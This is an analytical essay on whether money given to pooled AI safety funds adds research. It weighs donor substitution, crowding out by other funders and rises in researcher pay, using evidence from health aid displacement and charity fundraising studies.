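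The World Bank's accounts illustrate the difficulty. Total contributions rose from $12 billion in the 2006 financial year to almost $20 billion in 2010, according to Devpolicy's *Bilateralisation of the Bank?*. Nearly all the growth went into trust funds, which donors can restrict, while core contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries stayed at $7–8 billion. The trust fund money was additional if donors would have held core contributions flat anyway, but much of it was a shift if they would otherwise have raised core contributions by several billion. The disagreement is again about B, because the accounts are the same in both cases.

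Some evidence counts against the idea that pooled funds simply replace donors' other funding. Researchers at Duke University found that bilateral donors tend to cut health aid to a country at the same time as Gavi withdraws (Green, 2023, *When Gavi pulls health funding, do donor countries follow?*). If governments saw Gavi as a replacement for their own programmes, we would expect them to return when it left. In emergencies, grants from the UN's pooled Central Emergency Response Fund tend to come before bilateral aid, according to The Loop's *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid*. But common causes could produce both patterns. A country that grows richer may lose all its donors at once, and a worsening famine may attract them all, with the fastest fund arriving first.

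### The Pandemic Fund's promise

When the Pandemic Fund launched in November 2022, the head of its secretariat, Priya Basu, said of the contributions, "This is new money." Donors had by then pledged $1.4 billion and paid in $400 million, according to Brookings' *Global health financing after COVID-19 and the new Pandemic Fund*. Peter Baker of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, was less sure, warning in Devex's *The pandemic readiness fund is short on cash* that rich governments would be tempted to contribute from existing budgets.

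The *Closing the Gap Global Pandemic Fund Tracker* (2023) found $1.93 billion in public pledges from 26 contributors by July 2023, of which $1.12 billion had reached the fund. It counts a pledge as additional if the money is new compared with what donors had already committed to global health, foreign aid or other funding mechanisms, and it also considers each donor's budget rules. This is a sensible test, but it detects displacement only of money that a donor had already committed. If a government gives to the Pandemic Fund instead of raising its malaria budget next year, as it otherwise would have, its pledge still counts as additional.

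Brookings doubts the promise because of what happened to health aid in 2020. Health aid rose by 31% that year to $29.1 billion, and COVID-19 control accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. Aid for basic health care fell by about a third, to $2.3 billion, and aid for basic nutrition fell by 10%. This suggests donors move money between health purposes in an emergency. But the fund didn't exist until two years later, so these figures can't show where its money came from. Donors had also just started using a new reporting code for COVID-19, so some of the fall in basic health care aid may be due to relabeling.

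There appears to be no study comparing each donor's payments to the Pandemic Fund with what its health budget would otherwise have been. It is therefore unproven that donors kept their promise to give new money, and the pressure on aid budgets is a good reason to doubt that they kept it in full.

### Whether one appeal takes money from another

Economists have better data on private donors, though mostly on people who give much smaller sums. The main study, *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017), uses anonymised records of more than 100,000 people with accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation, a British nonprofit that handles donations. The records cover 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014, and include the exact date of each gift.

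In those years the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals. The researchers compared giving in the 20 weeks after each appeal with giving at other times:

| Recipients | First five weeks | All 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The committee and its 13 members | Up 381% | Up about 70% |
| All other charities | Up 10% | No change |
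| Health charities alone | Up | Down about 5% |

Other charities gained at first and then had a few weeks below normal, so donors seem to have brought forward gifts they were going to make anyway. Total giving was almost 7% higher over the 20 weeks. If the appeals had only moved money between charities, other charities would have lost about 4.5%, and the data rule out a loss that large. The two big annual charity telethons also raised total giving.

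Just over half of the account holders are among the top tenth of British donors, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for people who give to the smaller AI safety funds. But they cannot withdraw money from these accounts, so every pound in the data was already going to charity eventually. An appeal could increase giving only if it led people to pay in more, or to donate balances that would otherwise have stayed in the accounts for years. The researchers extended the window past 20 weeks and found no later dip in donations, though they could easily miss one spread thinly over several years.

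A later field experiment found more competition between charities. Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, randomised 7,686 German postal codes, two-thirds of which received Facebook video advertisements for Save the Children for 14 days in November 2017. From the start of the campaign to the end of the year, donations to Save the Children rose by €17.65 per million inhabitants per day, from an average of €129 in the areas without advertisements. Over the same period, donations to 23 similar charities fell by between €25 and €59 per million inhabitants per day, depending on the estimation method.

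Taken literally, the estimates imply that other charities lost more than the campaign raised. But only the larger estimate is statistically significant at even the loosest conventional level, and giving to the 23 charities already differed between the two groups of areas before the campaign. On a separate donation website, donations to children's projects fell relative to donations to other projects, but the fall was clear only during the campaign. Adena and Hager suggest that their advertisements may have taken Facebook slots that other charities would have filled.

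A new AI safety pool probably resembles the German campaign more than the British appeals, because there is no sudden disaster to prompt extra giving and its most likely donors already know of several similar funds. This suggests that d is well above 0 for small donors. Neither study covers someone who gives £1 million after months of conversation, so estimating d for large donors requires looking at each case.

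### The partners in the Alignment Project

When OpenAI gave its £5.6 million, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said in the UK government's announcement that the support "complements our internal alignment work". This describes the money's purpose but is compatible with any value of d, because it would be true whether OpenAI had found new money or taken the £5.6 million from another programme for outside researchers.

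The company might otherwise have topped up the AI Safety Fund, which it had helped to set up, or started its own grant programme. A cut to its internal safety team seems less likely to me, because £5.6 million is a small sum for a company of that size. With the invented values for the other inputs, the contribution adds about £3.5 million of research if d is 0, £1.8 million if d is 0.5, and £150,000 if d is 1. The company could narrow that range by publishing its grants to outside safety researchers for the years before and after the contribution.

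Canada contributed through parallel national grants. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) committed $1 million, presumably Canadian, to four projects. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The grants are part of a safety research programme that CIFAR already ran, with 12 existing projects. Three of the four lead researchers also hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which CIFAR supports.

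All this suggests that d is high. A programme with a budget for AI safety would probably have spent the money on AI safety, perhaps on the same people. But joining did not use up the programme's money, since CIFAR announced another $1 million for AI safety projects five weeks later. Even if d is 1, the partnership could add something through g, because the four teams also get specialised computing and expert support.

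The public record on other partners is thinner.

| Partner | Contribution | What would help to settle the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Sum unpublished | Its budget for outside grants before and after, since it expects to run other academic programmes |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits | Credits it gave to academic safety researchers in earlier years |
| UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | Sums unpublished | Which research budgets paid, and what those budgets paid for before |
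| Microsoft, Anthropic | Sums unpublished | Other grants to outside safety researchers |
| AISTOF | Sum unpublished | Alignment grants it would have made directly |

The face value of computing credits is their price, but they may cost Amazon much less if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. To a researcher, the credits are worth as much as the experiment they make possible, which could be more or less than the price.

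### Money that appears in two totals

CIFAR counts its four projects among the 16 in its own programme and also describes them as part of the Alignment Project. If UK AISI includes them in its 60 projects, adding the two programmes together counts them twice.

The Long-Term Future Fund's money is easier to trace. When its managers stepped back in 2026, about $3.7 million remained. The closing announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, allocated about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. The organisers expected the Lightcone round to pay out $15 million to $25 million, so money from the old fund could make up 11% to 19% of it.

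Suppose someone gave $100 to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and the money was still there when the fund ended. The Long-Term Future Fund counts $100 in donations, Lightcone Commons can count up to $75 in its round, and the Transformative AI Fund counts $25 in its starting balance. The three totals add up to as much as $200, but at most $100 reaches researchers.

All three figures can be correct for the amount each fund handled. To measure the size of the field, one can count either the original gifts or the money that reaches organisations doing the work, ignoring transfers between funders. The inflated totals come from mixing the two methods.

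For the transfer to Lightcone Commons, d is also close to 1. The old fund's managers felt bound to spend the balance on the purposes its donors intended, and they had already shared nearly all of their applications with the platform. Lightcone waived its fees, so k is 0. At the invented values, putting the whole $2.8 million through the round would add about $168,000 of research, all from choosing better projects.

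### Wealth from AI company shares

Much larger sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. He says that is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

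Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would hold $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and that roughly half the staff take part in a donation-matching scheme. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October.

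Little of this is earmarked for safety research. Anthropic says its safety work will continue inside the company and that the new fund is for other giving. It mentions the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use.

Even if the money is new to philanthropy, a pool may not have increased funding for safety research. The money exists because share prices rose, not because of any pool. An Anthropic employee who had already promised shares to charity was going to give them to someone, and one who joined the company out of concern about AI may well have chosen safety research anyway. A pool's managers can claim credit only for drawing money away from other causes or getting it to researchers sooner.

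These donations could also shrink quickly. If AI companies lost 80% of their value, which one of the people Austin Chen consulted thought quite possible, Anthropic's $100 billion would become $20 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion would become $26 billion. A donor who had pledged a sum in pounds rather than shares would bear that loss instead of the pool.

The share of the money that a donor would have given anyway, d, can change with share prices. Suppose a shareholder would give £1 million a year directly to safety research while prices hold, but only £200,000 a year after a crash. Before the crash, the shareholder signs a binding pledge to give a pool £1 million a year instead of making direct grants. While prices hold, d is 1 and the pledge adds almost nothing. After a crash, d falls to 0.2 and the pledge supplies £800,000 a year that the field would otherwise have lost,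 provided the donor can still pay.

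## Whether other funders give less to the supported projects

A donor whose money is all new to safety research can still add less than it gives, because other funders may give less in response. In the formula, w is the share of the contribution that they withdraw from the field. Suppose a pool gives £500,000 to a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The nonprofit was also asking a large foundation for £300,000, and its director was spending a day a week meeting smaller donors. After the grant, the foundation may give less, and the director may spend less time raising money from smaller donors.

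### How other money drops out

The foundation may see that the nonprofit can now pay its staff for a year and move on to the next applicant, much as the donors in the two-donor example cut their gifts when an outsider contributed. Foundations usually ask applicants what other money they have, so they will often know about the pool's grant before they decide. They are less likely to turn the nonprofit down if it has a convincing plan for spending another £300,000.

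Smaller donors may give less even if they don't know about the grant. Once it covers salaries, the director has less reason to fundraise and goes back to research, so people who would have given are never asked. Andreoni and Payne studied the records of more than 8,000 American charities and found that government grants reduced private donations by about three-quarters of the grant, almost entirely because the charities spent less on fundraising.

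At that rate, the £500,000 grant would cost the nonprofit £375,000 in donations. It would still be £125,000 better off, and its director would regain a day a week. But a charity that appeals to the public can lose donations just by sending fewer letters. An AI safety nonprofit with four funders loses money when its director lets a conversation with one of them lapse, which is a less gradual loss and easier to prevent.

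Funders can also hold back before anyone has paid, each waiting for another to fill the gap so that it can keep its own money for something else. Manifund calls this "funder chicken". Suppose a project costs £100,000 and two funders each think it is worth £150,000. A funder that pays alone gains £50,000 in net value, and if the two split the cost, each gains £100,000. But a funder that waits while the other pays gains £150,000.

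A funder should therefore wait if it is sure the other will pay, and pay if it is sure the other won't. If neither knows what the other will do, the only stable arrangement in which both behave alike is for each to pay half the time. Paying and waiting are then each worth £75,000 on average, and a quarter of the time neither funder pays.

A pool can make this worse just by announcing that it is considering a project, since both funders then have more reason to wait. If the pool takes eight months to decide, the project starts eight months late, even if nobody's total giving changes.

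### Leaving the project or leaving the field

A foundation that drops the nonprofit may spend its £300,000 on another safety project, and then the field loses little. To get from one project to the whole field, we need a second formula:

w = s(1 − rv)

- s is the share of the pool's grant that other funders withhold from the same project
- r is the share of the withheld money that they spend on other safety research
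- v is what a pound of that other research is worth, compared with a pound spent on the original project

In the example, the foundation withholds £300,000 after a grant of £500,000, so s is 0.6. If it spends 80% of the saving on other safety projects that are 90% as good, w is 0.6 × (1 − 0.72), or about 0.17. If it spends it all on malaria nets, w is 0.6. If it has to spend the money on safety and has an equally good project waiting, w is 0, however much it withholds.

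The value of v depends on whose judgment we use. A donor to animal charities once asked online whether giving $1,000 to a legal charity for chickens would lead bigger funders to give it $1,000 less, $500 less or no less. The donor reasoned that, in the worst case, the gift would be worth no more than a gift to one of those funders, which by the donor's own values might be only a third to a half as good. With s and r both at 1, w is then between 0.5 and 0.67. A donor who broadly agrees with Coefficient Giving about which research is good loses little when other funders give less, because v is close to 1.

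### The dispute over health aid

The largest body of evidence on w concerns governments in poorer countries, which may cut their own health budgets when foreign donors pay for health. Researchers measure displacement across a government's whole health budget, so money that moves from one clinic to another doesn't count. Their results therefore correspond to w, not s.

Farag (2009), in *Does Funding From Donors Displace Government Spending For Health In Developing Countries*, found that donor funding strongly substituted for government health spending, and that the effect was proportionately largest in low-income countries. In those countries, each dollar of aid was associated with a 14-cent fall in the government's own health spending.

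Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) estimated a much bigger figure in *Public financing of health in developing countries*. For each dollar of health aid that governments received between 1995 and 2006, they moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own money to other purposes. At $1.14, a dollar of aid would leave a country with 14 cents less for health than if it had received nothing. The government's own health spending appeared to rise where nongovernmental organisations received most of the aid.

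The data behind these figures are poor. Between 20% and 35% of the data points on government health spending were missing, according to the Harvard Gazette (2010), and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They also had to work out what governments spent from their own taxes. *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual approach, which is to subtract the aid that went through the government from total government health spending.

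That subtraction can make it look as if displacement occurred when it didn't. If a donor records $1 million as aid to a health ministry but pays it directly to foreign consultants, the money never enters the ministry's accounts. Subtracting it makes the government's own spending look $1 million lower than it is.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments may cut back because aid arrives, or donors may send more aid to countries whose governments spend little. Lu and colleagues used past values of variables such as aid and spending as "instruments", which help to predict this year's aid but are assumed to have no other connection with this year's spending. A standard test checks whether this assumption is plausible, but it becomes unreliable with too many instruments.

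In May 2012, two Stanford physicians, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid, published an essay arguing that a few extreme and doubtful data points had produced Lu and colleagues' result. They withdrew it the following month. In *Retraction*, Batniji and Bendavid (2012) explain that they had meant to use a model that allows for fixed differences between countries, but the published table came from a model that does not. With the intended model, the effect was about as large and as statistically significant as Lu and colleagues had found, so the outlier argument no longer counts against their study.

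A stronger objection came from David Roodman, an economist who had written widely used software for the same statistical method. In the Center for Global Development's *The Health Aid Fungibility Debate* (2012), he pointed out that the estimates in the Stanford essay barely changed when the suspect data were dropped, but did change when the statistical method was switched. He then reran the original analysis with far fewer instruments, and the test began to fail. The Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012) concludes that the correlation may well be real but nobody has shown what causes it. Roodman also thought complete displacement implausible, since it would mean that PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, had put nobody on treatment.

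The original team stood by its finding. Murray and colleagues gave the estimate as 46 cents, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 67 cents. The interval reflects only chance variation in the data, not invalid instruments or bad records, so the real uncertainty is larger.

In 2013, Dieleman and Hanlon extended the work to 107 countries and 16 years in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*. On average, a dollar of aid through governments displaced 62 cents of the government's own health spending, with an interval from 21 cents to $1.02. When they separated rises in aid from falls, an extra dollar lowered the government's own spending by 68 cents, while a one-dollar cut had no statistically detectable effect.

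If both results are right, unstable aid leaves the health budget lower than if the aid had never come. If aid rose by $1 one year and fell by $1 the next, the government would take out 68 cents and not put it back. In a simulation, Dieleman and Hanlon estimated that irregular payments between 1995 and 2010 caused a loss of $11.6 billion, or 26% of the aid.

The evidence that governments fail to replace lost aid is weak. The interval for a one-dollar cut runs from a further fall of 15 cents to a recovery of 79 cents, with a midpoint of a 32-cent recovery. It includes both zero and 68 cents, which would be a full recovery. The large aid cuts that the United States and Britain announced in early 2025 should eventually allow a better test. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025) takes these cuts into account in its projections.

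The economist Van de Sijpe argued that aid that never enters a ministry's accounts had distorted estimates of displacement. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon (2013) replied in *The fungibility of health aid*, adding 23 countries and four years of data and using two methods meant to deal with the error. They accepted that researchers should separate this aid from aid that goes through governments, but still found that aid through governments caused significant displacement.

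The latest estimate looks much smaller. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026) covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When aid given through the government rose by 1%, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026% the next year, both measured relative to the size of the economy. Aid given through charities and private organisations had no detectable effect on government spending.

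We can roughly convert those percentages to cents per dollar to compare them with the older results. Governments in the sample spent an average of 2.2% of GDP on health from their own money and received health aid worth 0.36% of GDP. A 0.026% fall in their own spending for each 1% rise in aid is therefore about 16 cents per extra dollar of aid, though allowing for chance, it could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 31 cents. In the model, about 69% of each year's change carries over into the next year, so a lasting rise in aid would eventually lower domestic spending by about 52 cents per dollar, which is close to the older estimates.

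This conversion relies on averages across very different countries. The effect it is based on also disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured money per person instead of relative to GDP.

| Estimate | Countries and years | Fall in government's own health spending per dollar of aid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farag | Low-income countries | $0.14 | |
| Lu and colleagues | Developing countries, 1995–2006 | $0.43 to $1.14 | |
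| The same study, as Murray and colleagues give it | Developing countries, 1995–2006 | $0.46 | $0.24 to $0.67 |
| Dieleman and Hanlon, average | 107 countries, 16 years | $0.62 | $0.21 to $1.02 |
| Dieleman and Hanlon, when aid rises | 107 countries, 16 years | $0.68 | $0.21 to $1.15 |
| Federspiel and Borghi, after one year, converted | 105 countries, 2005–2019 | $0.16 | $0.00 to $0.31 |

Averages also hide big differences between countries. After their retraction, Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, went back to the data that Lu's team had gathered. Some governments spent less of their own money as aid rose, while others spent the same or more. Batniji and Bendavid also cite research suggesting that governments in Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand raised their own HIV spending in response to donors' HIV money. They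 suspect that aid displaces more government spending when it pays for something the government already funded, and less when it extends an existing programme. A pool can apply this idea by asking whether its grant would pay for a research team's current work or for an expansion that nobody else has offered to fund.

Batniji and Bendavid also question whether displacement is bad. A government that moves money from clinics to water treatment may be serving its people well. They cite an analysis that found displaced aid did no worse than aid that stayed in its intended sector, judged by economic growth, spending on sectors that help the poor, and infant mortality. A donor who thinks AI safety is unusually neglected will probably worry more about money leaving the field.

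### Government grants and private gifts

A pooled fund that pays a research group is closer to a government subsidising a charity. *Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combines the results of earlier studies on whether private donors give less when government support rises. About two-thirds of the estimates showed donations falling, and one-third showed them rising.

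Estimates varied widely by research method. The 64-cent cut mentioned earlier comes only from experiments. In studies of real giving, an extra dollar of government support was associated with a 6-cent rise in donations.

Laboratory experiments probably overstate how much donors cut back, because participants see exactly how much others have given and no fundraiser asks them for more. Studies of real charities probably understate it, because a well-run charity attracts both government grants and private gifts, so the two can rise together even if the grants put some donors off. For an ordinary charity, the true effect of each grant dollar is probably between a 64-cent fall and a 6-cent rise in private giving. Andreoni and Payne's estimate of a 75-cent fall is outside that range, which shows how much the result depends on how researchers account for a charity's quality and fundraising.

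De Wit and Bekkers also found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to show donors cutting back than studies of direct government spending. A pool's grants resemble subsidies, which is a reason to expect a lower w. But AI safety funders usually see applicants' budgets, so they know almost as much as participants in an experiment. That is a reason to expect them to withdraw more from individual projects than the general public would.

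### What AI safety funders report

Nobody seems to have measured w for AI safety. The available evidence is testimony, and some of it is second-hand. In an online discussion of AI safety funding, one participant recalled reading that evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are less likely to support a project if they expect Coefficient Giving to fund it. The participant thought the source was one evaluator's published reflections from a year or two earlier but wasn't certain.

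The account is plausible, because an evaluator with a limited budget has good reason to save it for projects that no one else will fund. But it is evidence about s, and much less about w. An SFF evaluator who skips one project can recommend another in the same round, so most of the money stays in the field. Because Moskovitz is a main donor to both SFF and Coefficient, evaluators who leave a project to Coefficient are also partly changing which of his donations pays for it.

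The main danger in this behaviour is that SFF's evaluators expect Coefficient to fund a project, Coefficient's staff expect SFF to fund it, and neither does. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to collect the applications that both funders turned down and ask why.

In interviews for *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal*, government officials disagreed about whether Senegal spends less on health when donors pay.

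Timaeus appears to be a case of crowding in. The group studies how structure forms inside AI models as they train, and it began as a project planned to last six months. Its first funding was $143,000 in August 2023 from Manifund's regrantors, people to whom Manifund gives budgets for making grants. SFF gave $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient.

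The small funders' grants clearly did not cause large funders to step back. If SFF's $455,000 came only because of the first $143,000, then w for that first grant would be about −3.2. But Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, claims only that the early money let the group start months sooner. If so, SFF and Coefficient might have funded the same people a little later without it.

Manifund has calculated that if Timaeus had been a company, the $143,000 stake would now be worth $7.6 million, assuming that Timaeus deserves credit for a fifth of Resolution's grant. The figure counts money that came after the first grant, whether or not the grant caused it. Manifund also picked Timaeus as an example after it had succeeded, and the grant was less than 3% of the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme has had available. Estimating a rate would require the later history of Manifund's other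 grants and of similar groups that it turned down.

Small funders may also step back from a group like Timaeus once Coefficient takes over its funding, and that is often desirable. If they are good at finding unknown groups, the money they save may do more good in the next group they find than in Timaeus. In that case, v in the formula is above 1, and w can be negative even though s is positive.

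### When the pool itself steps back

A pool itself can also give less. If a donor contributes to it for a particular purpose, the pool can spend less of its general money on that purpose, and the donor has in effect paid for something else.

GiveWell, an American nonprofit that evaluates charities and recommends grants, may soon face this question at a large scale. In November 2026 Gavi announced that GiveWell would give up to $214 million to Gavi's malaria vaccine programme. The money comes from Coefficient Giving, and Gavi's board still has to approve the grant at its December meeting. Gavi had reduced its planned support through 2030 because it was short of money. With the grant, it would aim to support vaccination for 85% rather than 70% of eligible children in areas with moderate or high malaria transmission, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination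 in Africa* (2026).

It matters that Gavi made its cut before GiveWell's offer became public. Rethink Priorities' *Gavi marginal funding and fundraising support 2023* (2026), an analysis from 2023, predicted that in a shortfall Gavi would protect the programmes it had already committed to and slow down newer ones, including malaria vaccines. Extra money would then mostly save the newer programmes. The researchers had only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimate of the shortfall, about $0.7 billion in 2025, but they seem to have been right about where Gavi would cut.

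Still, Gavi might have restored part of the 15 percentage points by itself. In October 2026, Gavi and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, agreed a price cut of about 40% for one of the malaria vaccines, which should save around $50 million between 2027 and 2029. allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (2026) describes two possible uses for the savings: protecting up to a million more children against malaria and helping countries to reach more children with other vaccines. If Gavi would have spent the $50 million on malaria but now spends it on other vaccines because GiveWell is paying, the gift has displaced about 23% of its value. The money would still vaccinate children, so the loss depends on how much better malaria vaccines are than the alternatives.

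GiveWell faced a similar question in January 2022, when it recommended $5 million for PATH, a global health nonprofit, to speed up malaria vaccination in parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2026) explains that, after talking to Gavi, GiveWell estimated that a Gavi-supported rollout would begin in those areas in January 2024. It therefore counted the benefit as vaccination starting about a year earlier, not as vaccination that would otherwise never have happened. Events could still change that benefit, and an election did delay the rollout in Kenya. If the grant-funded rollout started three months late and Gavi's date stayed the same, about a quarter of the benefit would be lost.

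GiveWell also estimates additionality when it gives to other pools. One example is its grant of $10 million over two years to the UNFPA Supplies Partnership, a pooled fund that buys contraceptives for up to 54 countries. GiveWell expects the grant to provide about 920,000 couple-years of contraceptive protection that would not otherwise exist, or one for about every $11 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). A safety pool could likewise report only what its grants add to what it thinks would have happened anyway.

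GiveWell's malaria grants through the Global Fund, which start with $55 million, show the limits of earmarking. The Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026) announces the partnership, and Reid says the money is specifically for malaria and will go to a smaller number of badly affected countries. That keeps the Global Fund from spending GiveWell's money on tuberculosis, but doesn't by itself keep it from putting less of its other money into malaria in the same countries.

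The same thing could happen in an alignment pool. Suppose a pool plans to spend £2 million on ways of monitoring AI agents, and a company then contributes £1 million for the same work. If the pool still spends only £2 million in total on monitoring, the company has in effect paid for whatever the pool does with the £1 million it saved. If the pool publishes its spending plans, comparing those from before and after the contribution would reveal this.

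### A reasonable range for w

Health ministries are a poor guide to how AI safety funders behave. A government that saves money on health can spend it on anything else, but many AI safety funders set aside a budget for the field in advance and look for another project when they drop one. In the formula, r is therefore high for these funders and low for a finance ministry.

A government that receives health aid also decides whether to cut its own spending, whereas a pool's grant goes to a university or nonprofit that is separate from the other funders. Pooled grants are more like health aid sent through nongovernmental organisations, for which Lu's team and Federspiel and Borghi found no sign of displacement.

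The relative size of the other funder also matters. The ministries in Federspiel and Borghi's data spent about six times as much of their own money on health as they received in aid through the public sector. Coefficient's 2026 budget for catastrophic risks is nearly 30 times the size of the whole Alignment Project. A funder that large can offset a pool's grants by changing a few decisions, which suggests a high s for the projects it was considering.

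These rough, invented cases show how the pieces combine.

| Who reacts to the pool's grant | s | r | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety-only funder with good projects waiting | 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| A large foundation with a flexible safety budget | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| A foundation with many causes and few safety projects to choose from | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Cautious donors who treat the grant as an endorsement | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.14 |

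Crowding in, like crowding out, partly moves money around within the field. In the last row, each pound granted leads others to give the project 30p, but 60% of that comes out of other safety research, so the field gains only about 14p.

A range of −0.1 to 0.4 for w seems justified for most grants by an AI safety pool. The low end is close to the 6-cent rise in de Wit and Bekkers' observational studies. The high end is near the estimate by Lu's team for aid through governments, which should overstate the effect for funders with fixed safety budgets. A value outside the range needs a specific reason, such as a project that could not start without the pool or a funder that had already promised the full cost. With the invented values used earlier for the other inputs, a £1 million contribution adds about £568,000 of research if w is −0.1 and about £310,000 if w is 0.4.

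## Whether the money buys more research or shifts researchers and attention

Even if a donor's £1 million is new to the field and doesn't lead any other funder to give less, the pool still needs people to do the research. If the same researchers work the same hours as before, the money has changed only their pay or their employer. The formula accounts for this with p, the share of a contribution that higher prices absorb. Most of a research grant usually goes on salaries, so p depends mainly on how many more qualified people higher pay would attract.

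### Why pay can rise instead of output

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that research spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay, so when spending rises, at least one of the two must rise. A firm with a new grant can hire another scientist, but if the total number of scientists is fixed, it can only hire one away from another employer, and the extra spending ends up as higher pay. Romer distinguishes this from the usual worry about additionality, because it can happen even if every firm spends its whole subsidy on research.

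In an invented field, 500 researchers cost £200,000 a year each, for a total payroll of £100 million. A pool adds £1 million a year, and its grantees hire five people. If each 1% rise in pay brings 1% more researchers into the field, the 1% growth in payroll raises pay by about 0.5%, or £1,000 per researcher, and the field gains about 2.5 people. The other organisations still have the same budgets, so at the higher rate of pay they can afford 2.5 fewer people than before, a loss that no single organisation is likely to notice.

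The next table shows a range of responses to pay. The last column gives the formula's result for each p, using the invented values from earlier for the other inputs.

| Extra researchers for each 1% rise in pay | Rise in everyone's pay | Researchers the field gains | p | Added research from £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £2,000 | 0 | 1 | £0 |
| 1% | £1,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 | £242,000 |
| 4% | £400 | 4 | 0.2 | £387,000 |
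| As many as needed at current pay | £0 | 5 | 0 | £484,000 |

If a 1% rise in pay brings in e% more researchers, p is roughly 1/(1 + e). The value of 0.2 used so far therefore assumes quite a strong response. Spending on computing power lowers p, because a safety pool buys too little of it to affect the price. If 30% of the money goes on computing, p is about 70% of the figure in the table.

The supply of researchers tends to respond weakly to new money at first because training takes years. By Romer's count, an American doctorate costs a student another four to eight years of earnings. Higher pay also can't attract students who don't know about it, and they often can't find out what a doctorate leads to. Romer had an assistant start applications to the top ten graduate departments in each of six scientific and engineering subjects. None of the 60 supplied information on what its graduates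 earned, while seven of the top ten business schools included it in their application packs.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in a large government survey of workers. Higher spending raised their pay significantly, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30% to 50% too high.

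That range gives a rough value for p, the share of the money that goes on higher prices. If an estimate is 30% too high, £1.30 of apparent research is really £1, so p is 23%. If it is 50% too high, p is 33%. With these values, the formula's result falls from £387,000 to between £323,000 and £372,000.

Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a magazine column about Goolsbee's study, says that most of the money went to higher salaries. Goolsbee's abstract says only that a significant fraction did, which fits the 30% to 50% figure better. The column also reports that between 1968 and 1994 pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed, but did not rise in the same way for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence. This makes it less likely that Goolsbee's result reflects a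 general rise in engineers' pay.

Higher pay also raises costs for employers who receive no grant. A computer manufacturer without a federal contract had to pay its electrical engineers more because the Pentagon wanted them too, so it could afford less research. A small safety nonprofit can face the same problem when a pool gives a large grant to another organisation that hires the same kind of researchers.

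American defence spending was large enough to change pay across a whole profession, but an AI safety pool usually isn't. A pool can recruit software engineers from a labour market many times the size of the safety field, so p is probably low for them. It is probably much higher for the few people who can lead a group in alignment theory, because nobody can train more of them quickly.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

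Instead of training new people, funders can persuade experienced scientists to switch from other subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated what that costs in medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also publishes requests for applications on topics it has picked. Myers looked at which scientists responded to these requests, how close the topic was to their earlier work, and how much money was on offer. The data cover 453 requests from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each.

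Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but similarity to researchers' earlier work had a much larger effect. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

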